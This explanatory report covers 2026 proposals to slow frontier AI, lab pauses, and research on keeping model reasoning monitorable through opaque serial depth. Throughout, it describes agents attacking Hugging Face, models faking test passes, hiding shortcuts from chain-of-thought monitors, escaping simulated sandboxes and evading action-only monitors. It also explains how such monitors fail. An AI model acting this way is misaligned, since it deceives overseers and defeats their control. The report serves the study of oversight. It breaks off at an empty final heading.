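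The last difficulty is that the body would be American, and Manyika, in his interview with Curi, doubted that safety can be handled country by country. Hassabis accepts that AI will affect the whole planet and presents the US effort as a starting point for shared standards. A condition on access to the American market would affect foreign companies that want to sell there, but it would do little about a foreign open model that people can download and run at home. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months such models could have dangerous capabilities beyond any government's control. Other countries would also have to trust the results. For decades many relied on the FAA's judgement of American aircraft, but after the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the plane before the United States did.

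### Amodei's call to slow down

Hassabis writes in his essay that the framework "could be ratcheted up" if the situation became serious enough, to the point of coordinating a slowdown among the frontier labs. He doesn't specify what would trigger a slowdown, who would decide, or how long it would last. Two weeks after he published the essay, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, critics of the statement complained of regulatory capture and naivety about China, and asked why an industry that could stop its own work should want Washington to stop it.

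On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was time to slow down. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been badly misaligned but not very powerful, and he feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. When others first proposed a pause in 2023, he had seen little use for the extra time, because the models of the day were too weak to show how a dangerous one might go wrong.

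Amodei wants to slow progress without halting training, and he proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, with desks, badges and laptops. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The first step fills the gap in Hassabis's plan, because evaluators inside a lab can examine how it trains its models and how it uses them before release.

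Altman quickly committed OpenAI to admitting evaluators, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Legg was more guarded, calling the proposal "worth considering" and "interesting directionally", Constantin reports. Hassabis had already gone further in writing in July. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that other technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

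Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and for that reason doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Amodei asks for far too little. He compares the labs to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop but offers to slow to 50.

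### What companies have done alone

OpenAI has paused some of its work more than once. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and the company has introduced written safety cases.

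These pauses show that a leading lab can stop to fix a specific fault and then start again, but they are poor evidence that it could slow down for long. The August and September pauses lasted about 25 days in total, while Amodei wants a year or two. The August pause covered only part of the training. OpenAI's business continued during the second pause, and on 29 September, two days before that pause ended, the company presented a range of products designed to make its AI more persistent and independent. No rival had to match either pause, and outsiders could not confirm what had stopped.

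In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the labs share safety standards. Anthropic has since delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). It has also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making AI more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this far too short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that a dangerous model is six generations away, in which case the waiting periods would total 84 days. The real delay would probably be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

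### What a coordinated slowdown would need

Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly, although all would gain from cooperating. For example, two labs might each score 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 points and its rival gets 0. Each lab scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1 point each.

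A penalty can change this. If inspectors catch a lab that races with probability d, and it then loses F points, slowing down becomes the better choice when

d × F > 1.

If inspectors catch every violation, any penalty larger than the gain from a violation is enough to deter it. If they catch only one in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. Penalties therefore have to be very heavy when verification is weak, and governments may hesitate to impose them on companies they regard as national assets.

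Some violations would be easy to catch. A large training run needs a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, and inspectors could count chips and read meters. They would find it harder to tell what the chips are doing, because the same ones train models and serve customers. Better methods would also weaken any fixed limit on computing power. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, then after one year a training run within the limit could achieve what would originally have taken nearly three times as much. Embedded evaluators could see the code and the research plans, and Amodei regards them as the key to verifying any promise about pace. As a precedent, he cites supervisors who work among a bank's employees.

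American antitrust law is the other obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree on restraints of trade, and an agreement to delay better products looks a lot like one. Amodei has asked the US government for waivers. A Justice Department promise not to prosecute would help, but states and private companies could still sue. Hassabis does not mention it, but a standards body modeled on FINRA and supervised by a federal agency could order a slowdown with much less legal risk than the labs would face if they arranged one themselves. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed the exchange's members to fix commissions because Congress had put a federal agency in charge of supervising them. Congress would first have to create similar supervision for an AI standards body.

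In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for such legislation, including compulsory auditing and a speed limit on self-improvement. Such a law would still bind only companies under US jurisdiction. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury objects that "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". Amodei also rejects a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep export controls on chips while the US and Chinese governments negotiate. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither could use it to check how fast the other was training its models.

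## The case for keeping AI reasoning readable

In the summary of *The case for reasoning transparency* on the DeepMind Institute home page, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers should keep a model's chain of thought readable so that people can keep monitoring it for "scheming and deception". New model designs could hide more of an AI's reasoning. According to Сизов (2026), in *Google DeepMind запускає інститут для розширення дискусії щодо загального ШІ*, Shah and Dragan hold that this loss of readability is not inevitable, and that developers and regulators should face the safety trade-off directly.

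They consider two rules. Regulators could limit *opaque serial depth*, roughly how much step-after-step computation a model can do without leaving readable reasoning, or require developers to show that a less readable system is still as easy to monitor. 24matins' *Google DeepMind lance un institut dédié aux enjeux de l'AGI* (2026) describes both.

The concern predates the institute. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Their co-authors included Dragan, Legg, OpenAI's Mark Chen, and researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak welcomed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss the subject in the documents they publish with new models.

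### Why a model writes down its plans

Nearly all of today's language models are Transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the model runs once through a fixed stack of layers, from bottom to top. Each layer can use the results of lower layers, both at this point in the text and at earlier points. But results at the top of the stack can return to the bottom only through the token the model has just written. Reasoning that takes more consecutive steps than the stack can perform therefore has to pass through the text, which Korbak and colleagues summarize as "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks".

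People can follow a model's written reasoning because models first learn by predicting human writing and so tend to use words in the same sense that people do.

Scheming is often a hard task in this sense. To fake a passing grade on a programming job, an agent has to find out what the grader checks, think of a change that satisfies the check without doing the work, and make sure that nothing else looks odd. If it needs the chain of thought to plan all that, a second AI model reading along can raise an alarm. In OpenAI research from 2025, a monitor that saw only an agent's actions caught 60 per cent of the cases in which the agent quit its tests early to look as if it had passed. A monitor that also read the reasoning caught 95 per cent, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

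A simple lie, by contrast, may take so few steps that the model can compute it within a single pass without writing out any reasoning about it.

### Measuring opaque serial depth

Shah had published a way to measure this limit six months before the essay. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step. Only operations that must happen one after another add to the length, so a million simultaneous multiplications count as one step.

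Brown-Cohen and colleagues borrow *circuit depth* from the theory of computation. Counting layers would be simpler, but engineers disagree about what a layer is, and some layers do much more than others. To find the circuit depth, they break a network down into elementary operations, each of which either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Adding eight numbers has a depth of three, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last two sums.

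Different circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest:

Depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C.

The circuits must not be enormous compared with the network (formally, their size must be polynomial in the number of parameters). Otherwise, a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit, and every model would look incapable of thought. To measure *opaque* depth, the analyst marks the points in the computation that people can read, such as the written tokens, and takes the greatest depth between consecutive readable points.

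Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a tiny network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four neurons each. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps. The second multiplies (1 step), adds four numbers (2) and applies the function (1), which takes 4. The output multiplies (1) and adds four numbers (2), which takes 3. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

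Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is practically impossible, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, these bounds range from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest, each at its maximum text length. The bound for the largest model is 11,322 + 20 × log₂T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds only 20 steps.

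### Written steps and hidden states

A toy example shows how much a model's design can change this. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 consecutive steps, and three models have 50 layers each, with each layer doing one step.

The model that writes out its reasoning performs 50 steps before it has to produce a token, so its opaque serial depth is 50. It needs at least 20 passes through its layers, and every pass ends in a token that a monitor can read.

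Another model runs through its layers twice before writing each token. Its depth is 100, and it can solve the problem with 10 tokens.

The last model writes nothing until it has finished. At the end of each pass, it feeds its *hidden state*, the long list of numbers its top layer produced, back into the bottom layer. It also makes 20 passes and does the same 1,000 steps, but a monitor sees only the answer, so the opaque serial depth is 1,000.

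Real tokens don't divide a problem this neatly, and 20 tokens would make only a short sentence. The model could also use some of them on something irrelevant. So the model's depth limits how much reasoning it can do without writing it down, but doesn't guarantee that the text will explain the rest.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how the depth grows for several existing and proposed designs. In the table, L is the number of layers and T is the number of tokens.

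| Design | What it can pass on unread | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | Results within one pass | Grows with L, and very slowly with T |
| Recurrent network | A hidden state, from each token to the next | Grows with L + T |
| Hidden-state chain of thought | The top layer's output, fed back to the bottom | Grows with L × the number of hidden reasoning steps |
| Stored memory in unreadable form | Hidden states kept from one conversation to the next | No limit from the design itself |

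According to *Opaque serial depth*, a post on a researcher's personal site, Shah said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that today's Transformers are wide but shallow, meaning that they do a lot of work in parallel and little in sequence. If the largest Gemma 3 model reasoned for 1,000 steps in hidden states, the bound on its opaque serial depth would rise from 11,662 to nearly 12 million.

### Who decides what is readable?

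The result depends heavily on which points the analyst marks as readable, as Google's DiffusionGemma shows. It is a *diffusion* model, which drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it over many rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives the model a bound of 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model, if people can understand the intermediate drafts and the other data carried from round to round. If they cannot, the same calculation gives 608,016, or 28.6 times the Gemma 4 figure.

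Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to judge whether humans can understand the data at a given point in a model's computation. One is to test whether people, or AI models standing in for them, can use that data to answer questions about the computation. The other is to look at what the training rewarded. Data that the model learned to produce by imitating human text will probably make sense to humans, but this argument weakens as developers add training that rewards only correct answers.

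Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, based its own version of the measure on a model's training history. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) counts a point in the model as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable output there, and if nobody has since widened the range of outputs or taught the model to treat them as another kind of data. An auditor can determine this from the design and the training plan before training starts. Redwood found that depth by this measure has grown only slowly in open models over recent years, mostly in line with the number of layers. Until 2026, then, developers had been making models much more capable without giving them much more room for reasoning that people can't read.

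### The alarm over OpenAI's Astra

On 1 September 2026, two weeks before the essay appeared, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new Astra model with a technique called *recurrent depth*. A model built this way, also known as a looped Transformer, runs its calculations through some of its layers more than once before it writes a token, like the second model in the toy example. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that looping is commercially attractive because it gets more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model.

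Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project reacted with an expletive. Both had co-written the 2025 paper with Chen of OpenAI. They feared *neuralese*, reasoning in a form that people cannot reliably read.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring the chain of thought and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny the use of recurrence. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's post.

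If Pachocki is right, Astra is far from neuralese. In the toy example, doubling the depth cuts the minimum number of written tokens from 20 to 10, while passing hidden states means the model has to write only the answer. But outsiders cannot check his figure, because OpenAI has not published the design of either model and he did not explain how he measured depth. An auditor could settle the factual part of the dispute by running Google DeepMind's open-source calculator on both designs in confidence and publishing the results. The calculator needs only a model's architecture.

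It would not satisfy those who object to the precedent. They think no company should give up any readability for performance, because a small loop makes a larger one easier to justify. Each new model could stay "within a factor of two" of the one before, and five such steps could multiply the depth by 32. A fixed ceiling on depth would prevent this.

### Models can also hide reasoning without a new design

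A model's reasoning can become less informative while its architecture stays the same. In October 2026, Google described such a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to its written reasoning. A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, which would have looked like a great improvement to someone reading the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

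OpenAI had seen the same thing in its 2025 research. Naru News reports that when OpenAI penalised an agent for mentioning cheating in its reasoning, the agent stopped mentioning it but still cheated, though less often. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* attributes this to a gap between what a model writes and what it computes. The model keeps the computation that earns the reward and drops the words that lower its score. Google gives its accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. That policy is sensible, and it is a small sacrifice compared with giving up a new architecture.

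Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, also reduces the need to write out reasoning. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. An experienced chess player sees at a glance what a beginner has to work out move by move, and a better model may likewise fit more useful thought into the same number of steps. This effect is harder to avoid than a badly aimed penalty, because every developer wants better pretraining.

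The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (sealed-off environments for testing software), and recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions than earlier models had. This makes written reasoning more valuable, since monitoring actions alone is the main alternative and is becoming less effective. The institute says that other methods cannot yet fully replace written reasoning.

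Pachocki's figure therefore addresses only part of the worry about Astra, because a newer model can do far more than an older one within the same opaque serial depth.

### Does the text reflect the real reasoning?

Some researchers doubt that the chain of thought was ever a reliable record of a model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by adding hints about the answer to questions and looking for cases in which the model changed its answer to match. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time, according to Naru News.

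This is strong evidence against treating the text as a faithful account of the model's reasoning. It is weaker evidence against monitoring, because using a hint takes almost no thought. The model can copy the suggested answer in a single pass, and the argument from serial depth doesn't imply that it would write down such an easy step. The more relevant test is a task that the model cannot do well without writing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which researchers tried to get models to do such tasks while hiding what they were doing from a monitor, and the models struggled to do so.

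The models of 2025 were much weaker, however, and the UK institute's findings suggest that this result is going out of date. Brown-Cohen and colleagues themselves expect that a developer who deliberately trained a model to hide information in its text would eventually succeed. They also point out that a readable token shows only part of the computation and need not explain the method. Repeating those two studies on each new generation of models would settle the matter. If models begin to escape detection on tasks that require the chain of thought, Shah and Dragan's case loses its main support.

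The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Google and OpenAI, takes a middle position. It advises companies to monitor models' reasoning as one layer of defence among several, and to develop and publish standard tests of how well people can monitor each model.

### The case for a limit on depth, and its costs

A limit on opaque serial depth would be easier to enforce than most rules about AI. A model's design determines its depth, so a company could check whether the model was legal before paying to train it. Google DeepMind's calculator can work out the depth in a few seconds.

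The rule would have to specify how to calculate depth, though, because the automatic method overestimates Gemma 3's depth by about 28 per cent compared with careful calculation by hand. If the limit were 10,000, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would be legal by the hand calculation (8,754) and illegal by the automatic one (11,268). Regulators would also have to decide whether each new kind of intermediate data counts as readable, and that decision can change the calculated depth 26-fold, as with DiffusionGemma. A company with a lot of money at stake would argue hard that its hidden states were readable.

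A strict limit would also forbid some safe designs. A looped model might turn out to write as openly as any other, but the limit would keep people from finding out. The limit would also fail to catch the losses described by Google and by Wang and colleagues, because neither a penalty on written reasoning nor better pretraining changes a model's depth. Redwood designed its measure to ignore ordinary training after the first stage, so it is stable enough to use in a rule but would not detect Google's accident.

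### The case for a duty to prove monitorability, and its costs

Under the alternative rule, developers could use any architecture if they showed that people could monitor the result equally well. The rule would cover every cause of hidden reasoning because the test measures what a monitor can find out.

Researchers can test this by changing the prompt in some runs, for instance by adding a hint, and seeing whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning which runs they changed. They can also ask the monitor which steps the model used to reach a correct answer, or ask it to predict something about the final response, such as whether the code contains a deliberate flaw. A company could run the same tests on its new model and on an older one that writes out its reasoning.

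Showing that a monitor works "equally well" on a new model takes many test cases. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of bad behaviour in the old model and 93 per cent in the new one. With 200 test cases for each model, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 percentage points, so the gap could easily be chance. The testers would need roughly 1,100 cases per model for a gap of that size to reach two standard errors. They would also have to decide whether two points matter. If the model takes a million actions a day and one in ten thousand is bad, the monitor would miss seven bad actions a day instead of five.

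In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the existing benchmarks. She thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". On her account, a duty to prove monitorability would require companies to prove something that nobody yet knows how to prove. The duty would also apply after training, when the company had already paid for the model and had a strong reason to find the evidence sufficient.

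The two rules would work better together. A model below a fixed depth would need only routine monitoring tests, while a deeper one would need much stronger evidence and an outside review. Redwood's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* comes close to this. Companies would report opaque serial depth and share their evidence with outside reviewers about every six months, and possibly whenever a new architecture makes a near-frontier model significantly deeper. The reviewers would run their own experiments and publish the findings, with trade secrets removed. Reports would also cover internal prototypes near the frontier, whereas Hassabis's plan covers only models that a company is preparing to release.

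### What readability costs, and whether rivals would pay it

Reasoning in text is slow for a computer because each token carries little information. In a test model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, a token is one of 151,936 possibilities, or about 17 bits. The hidden state has 2,048 numbers, or 32,768 bits at 16 bits each. A model that passes on hidden states can therefore carry up to about 1,900 times as much information from one step to the next. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that neuralese, or reasoning in hidden states instead of text, is strictly more powerful in the limit.

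The post also gives reasons why the limit may be far off. Despite much effort, nobody had made neuralese work at scale when the post appeared, and large recurrent models are slow to train. A standard Transformer can learn from every position in an existing text at once, because the text already contains each next word. If each position needs the hidden state from the previous one, the model has to process them in order. This slow training has protected readable reasoning better than any agreement between companies, but a modest loop such as the one reported in Astra avoids most of the slowdown.

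Developers can also make a model more efficient without increasing its depth, and so without adding hidden steps. The test model is a *mixture of experts*, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. Its calculated depth is 4,096, compared with 11,268 for a Gemma 3 model that uses about as many parameters per token. Some of that difference arises because the test model has fewer layers.

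Nobody has published how much performance Astra gains from recurrence, or how much a limit on depth would hurt other companies. Most of them could do without a gain of a few per cent, but if the gain is large, a lab that held back alone would lose customers to the others. In the comments under *13 arguments about a transition to neuralese AIs*, a reader predicted that every AI company would adopt neuralese if it brought meaningfully better capabilities, and the author agreed. If Google followed Shah and Dragan's advice, the only result could be that a company with less readable models takes the lead.

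This is a good argument against relying on restraint by individual companies, and it may be why Shah and Dragan address regulators as well as developers. A common limit would put each company at less of a disadvantage, because its rivals would face it too. It would also affect OpenAI, Google's competitor, first, so readers have some reason to be wary. But Shah and his colleagues published their measure in March, months before the report on Astra, and interpreted strictly, it would also flag Google's own DiffusionGemma.

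Companies have some selfish reasons to keep reasoning readable. Hashim notes that engineers use it to find out why an agent failed, and that many people have argued OpenAI could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face much sooner if it had monitored its agents' reasoning better. Customers may also want readable reasoning, particularly where they have to answer for a decision. In *Suspicious Minds*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Winter (2026) argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that making AI more capable must not reduce scrutiny of it.

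Any common rule would also need companies to disclose more than they do now. The public learned of Astra's design from an anonymous source, and OpenAI then released one approximate figure. A rival deciding whether to hold back would have had no better information.

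## The view that AGI will be a society of agents

Shah and Dragan's two rules would apply to one model at a time, but Bratton and colleagues think AGI may come "through societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model". They write that for many applications today, the best agent is a framework that divides the work among several models. In *Agent networks*, Neely (2026) quotes their line that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude". For example, one model might plan a market report while a few others look up figures and another checks the sums, though the customer sees a single assistant.

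*Orchestration* means running such a group by choosing which model does which part, what each one may see and use, and how to combine the results. The software that does this is called a *harness* or *scaffold*. Bratton and colleagues expect a group's intelligence to lie more in the scaffold's "embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms" than in any one agent. Similarly, a good hospital treats patients better than its best surgeon could alone, and its procedures outlast the staff. Bratton and colleagues also claim that a good harness can often beat a single model that is nominally smarter.

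Biologists use *symbiosis* to mean different organisms living in close association, whether both benefit or one lives off the other. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas are also interested in *symbiogenesis*, in which several organisms combine into a new one. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?*, they ran a working group on it with the sociologist James Evans on 17 and 18 September, with some funding from Google. Evans described the possibility that AI "in some sense becomes part of us".

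A society of agents could meet the directors' definition of AGI even if none of its members did. For example, a model that cannot count the chairs in a photograph could pass the photograph to one that can.

Ananthaswamy (2026), in *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, traces this view to Marvin Minsky, who argued in 1986 that a mind consists of many small processes, none of which can think. Google DeepMind researchers had also argued before the institute existed that AGI might take this form, as Liang and Hsiao reported in *DeepMind argues AGI may emerge as network of AI agents*. Others at the lab give groups of agents a smaller role. Genewein and the lab's longer paper *From AGI to ASI* (2026) both list better coordination as one of four routes beyond AGI.

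### The argument from major transitions

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry made the term *major transition* standard in biology in 1995. In most of their examples, things that used to reproduce on their own come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The mitochondria that power our cells descend from free-living bacteria that began living inside another cell. Later, single cells joined into animals and plants, and some solitary insects evolved to live in colonies in which most members never breed. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also counted new ways of passing on information, such as human language.

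Bratton and colleagues argue that these transitions, from multicellularity to cultural evolution, were "highly social", and that the next growth of intelligence will be too. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas develop the argument in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), where they say that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new social unit rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence, they write, grew with the size of the group. Language then let each generation build on what the last one knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate beyond the lifetimes of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, so in their view the system was more intelligent than he was. They see language models, which learn from the accumulated record of human communication,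 as continuing the sequence. They therefore call the traditional picture of the singularity, one titanic mind improving itself, "almost certainly wrong".

The primate example is weaker than they suggest. They cite the hypothesis that living in larger groups favoured larger brains, which includes the improvement in individual hardware that they play down. The link is also disputed. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Chimpanzees also do not develop writing or law, however many of them live together. Human societies accumulate knowledge partly because each member can learn a language, which suggests that a society of agents also needs capable members.

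Reasoning from the pattern has a more general problem. Biologists identified the major transitions in hindsight, from a single history of life. Natural selection also couldn't build one enormous brain and run it on a power station's output, whereas AI developers can do something quite like that. The history is a reason to study groups of agents, but it can't establish that a single model will fall short.

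### Many voices in one model

Agüera y Arcas and Evans have more direct evidence from inside AI models. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), which they wrote with Kim, Lai and Scherrer, examines models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out long chains of thought. Much of this text resembles a conversation. When a model works on a sum, one voice might propose an answer, another might object that the answer uses the same number twice, and a third might suggest starting again.

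To find out where the habit came from, they took models without this training and rewarded them only for correct answers. The models still began to write more conversationally. In another experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned some models on reasoning written as dialogue and others on reasoning written as monologue. The dialogue group then improved considerably faster. This is good evidence that the conversational form helps models learn to reason, because the comparison isolates it.

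The implications for the debate about societies are less clear. Evans and colleagues conclude that robust reasoning is social even within one mind, and that developers should build richer groups, with hierarchies, specialists and several discussions running in parallel. But in the experiment, a single model produced all the voices in one text. If a model can benefit from arguing with itself, developers may have less need for a society.

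### Do agents meet the biological conditions?

Cells and insects needed more than the benefits of cooperation to form lasting groups. A member that took those benefits but kept its own resources would usually have left more offspring, and its descendants would have taken over. The most successful groups prevented this because their members shared a route to reproduction and the group suppressed cheats.

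*Hamilton's rule* describes the effect of shared reproduction. Natural selection favours helping a relative when

r × b > c,

where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. Cells in one body all descend from a single fertilised egg, which puts r at about 1, and any help worth more than it costs pays off. A skin cell also has no way to pass on its genes except by keeping the body alive. Even so, cells mutate, and some of them multiply at the body's expense, which is cancer. The body responds with immune cells and with genes that make damaged cells kill themselves. Honeybee workers do their own policing by eating eggs that other workers lay.

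Copies of one AI model seem to pass the test of relatedness easily. They all start from the same weights, much as a body's cells all come from one egg, and those weights normally stay fixed while the copies work, so the copies cannot mutate as cells do. Evans and colleagues describe agents that split into copies, give each copy a subtask and recombine the results, which resembles the way cells specialise.

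Agents that share weights, however, don't necessarily share a route to reproduction. An agent has no offspring, and its behaviour influences the next version of the model only if developers train on what it did, so much depends on what they reward. Suppose ten copies repair a program together and the developer rewards each one for the bugs it fixes itself. Training will strengthen habits such as grabbing the easy bugs and keeping useful findings private, even though all ten copies are identical. If the developer instead rewards all ten for whether the program works, training encourages helping, but a copy that did nothing gets the same reward as the one that did most of the work. A company can therefore come close to the biological condition, but it has to design the training to achieve it.

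Close relatedness also does nothing to protect outsiders. Agents that cooperate perfectly with one another can still act against their developer's wishes, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Identical copies are likely to share blind spots, so one that checks another's work may miss the same error.

The societies that Bratton and colleagues describe are much more mixed than this. They include people and institutions, and could include models from rival companies. These members reproduce separately. Google can copy Gemini without asking OpenAI, and people have children without involving either company. Such a society is therefore not a major transition in the strict sense, and it is more like a city than a body. Evans and colleagues write of intelligence "growing like a city". Cities limit cheating through courts, contracts and reputation, and Evans and colleagues want digital equivalents for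 agents, which they call *institutional alignment*. Human societies are the best precedent they have, but human institutions took thousands of years to develop and still fail to stop many cheats.

### Where people fit

Evans and colleagues call a combination of people and AI a *centaur*. One person may direct many agents, one AI may serve many people, or many of each may work together in groups that keep changing. A person might belong to several such groups in a day. Evans and colleagues expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and later trillions, and say people will remain "in the loop".

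Evans and colleagues argue that a court works because "judge" and "attorney" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Bratton and colleagues write that performance does not depend directly on whether a human, an AI or a mixed group occupies a role. If so, an employer who can fill a role with software at a hundredth of the cost has no performance-related reason to keep a person in it. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, accepts this point about performance but does not extend it to responsibility. He writes that anyone may fill the role, but "someone named has to own the system that fills it".

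The biology is not very comforting either. Mitochondria have been part of a successful partnership for more than a billion years, but in that time they have lost nearly all their genes, many of them to the host cell's nucleus, and they can no longer live outside the cell. Someone who hopes that AI will become part of us should probably also ask whether we might become a small and dependent part of it.

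### What could a group have that one model lacks?

A simpler, opposing view is that the quality of the best model matters most, and that running a thousand copies of it is just one way to spend computing power, like letting it think for longer. In *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights*, the blogger Jozefiak (2026) asks, "When you add the second agent, what did you actually add?" He answers that if the second agent is the same model reading the same material, you added compute.

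So the main question is whether a group gains something that a single model with equal compute lacks. An invented example shows why this is hard to tell. Suppose a puzzle needs two discoveries, one after the other, and each attempt at a discovery has a 10 per cent chance of success. The developer has 40 attempts in total and can divide them among twenty agents that work alone, with two attempts each, let the twenty agents share what they find after each round, or give all 40 to one agent that keeps notes.

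| Arrangement | Rounds | Chance of solving the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty agents working alone | 2 | 18% |
| Twenty agents sharing discoveries | 2 | 77% |
| One agent keeping notes | 40 | 92% |

It would take about 147 isolated agents to match the 20 that share, because an isolated agent has to make both discoveries itself. But the single agent does better than the sharing group, because it can start on the second discovery as soon as it has made the first. The group's only advantage is speed, since it takes two rounds instead of 40.

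Real agents differ from this example in ways that may favour groups. A model's performance often falls as its notes get longer, and it can keep pursuing a bad idea that a fresh copy would drop. A group can also combine models with different training, or agents with access to different private data. A single model cannot make up for missing data by thinking longer. But agents lose information whenever they summarise their work for one another. Experiments are needed to determine which effects are larger.

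### What the experiments found

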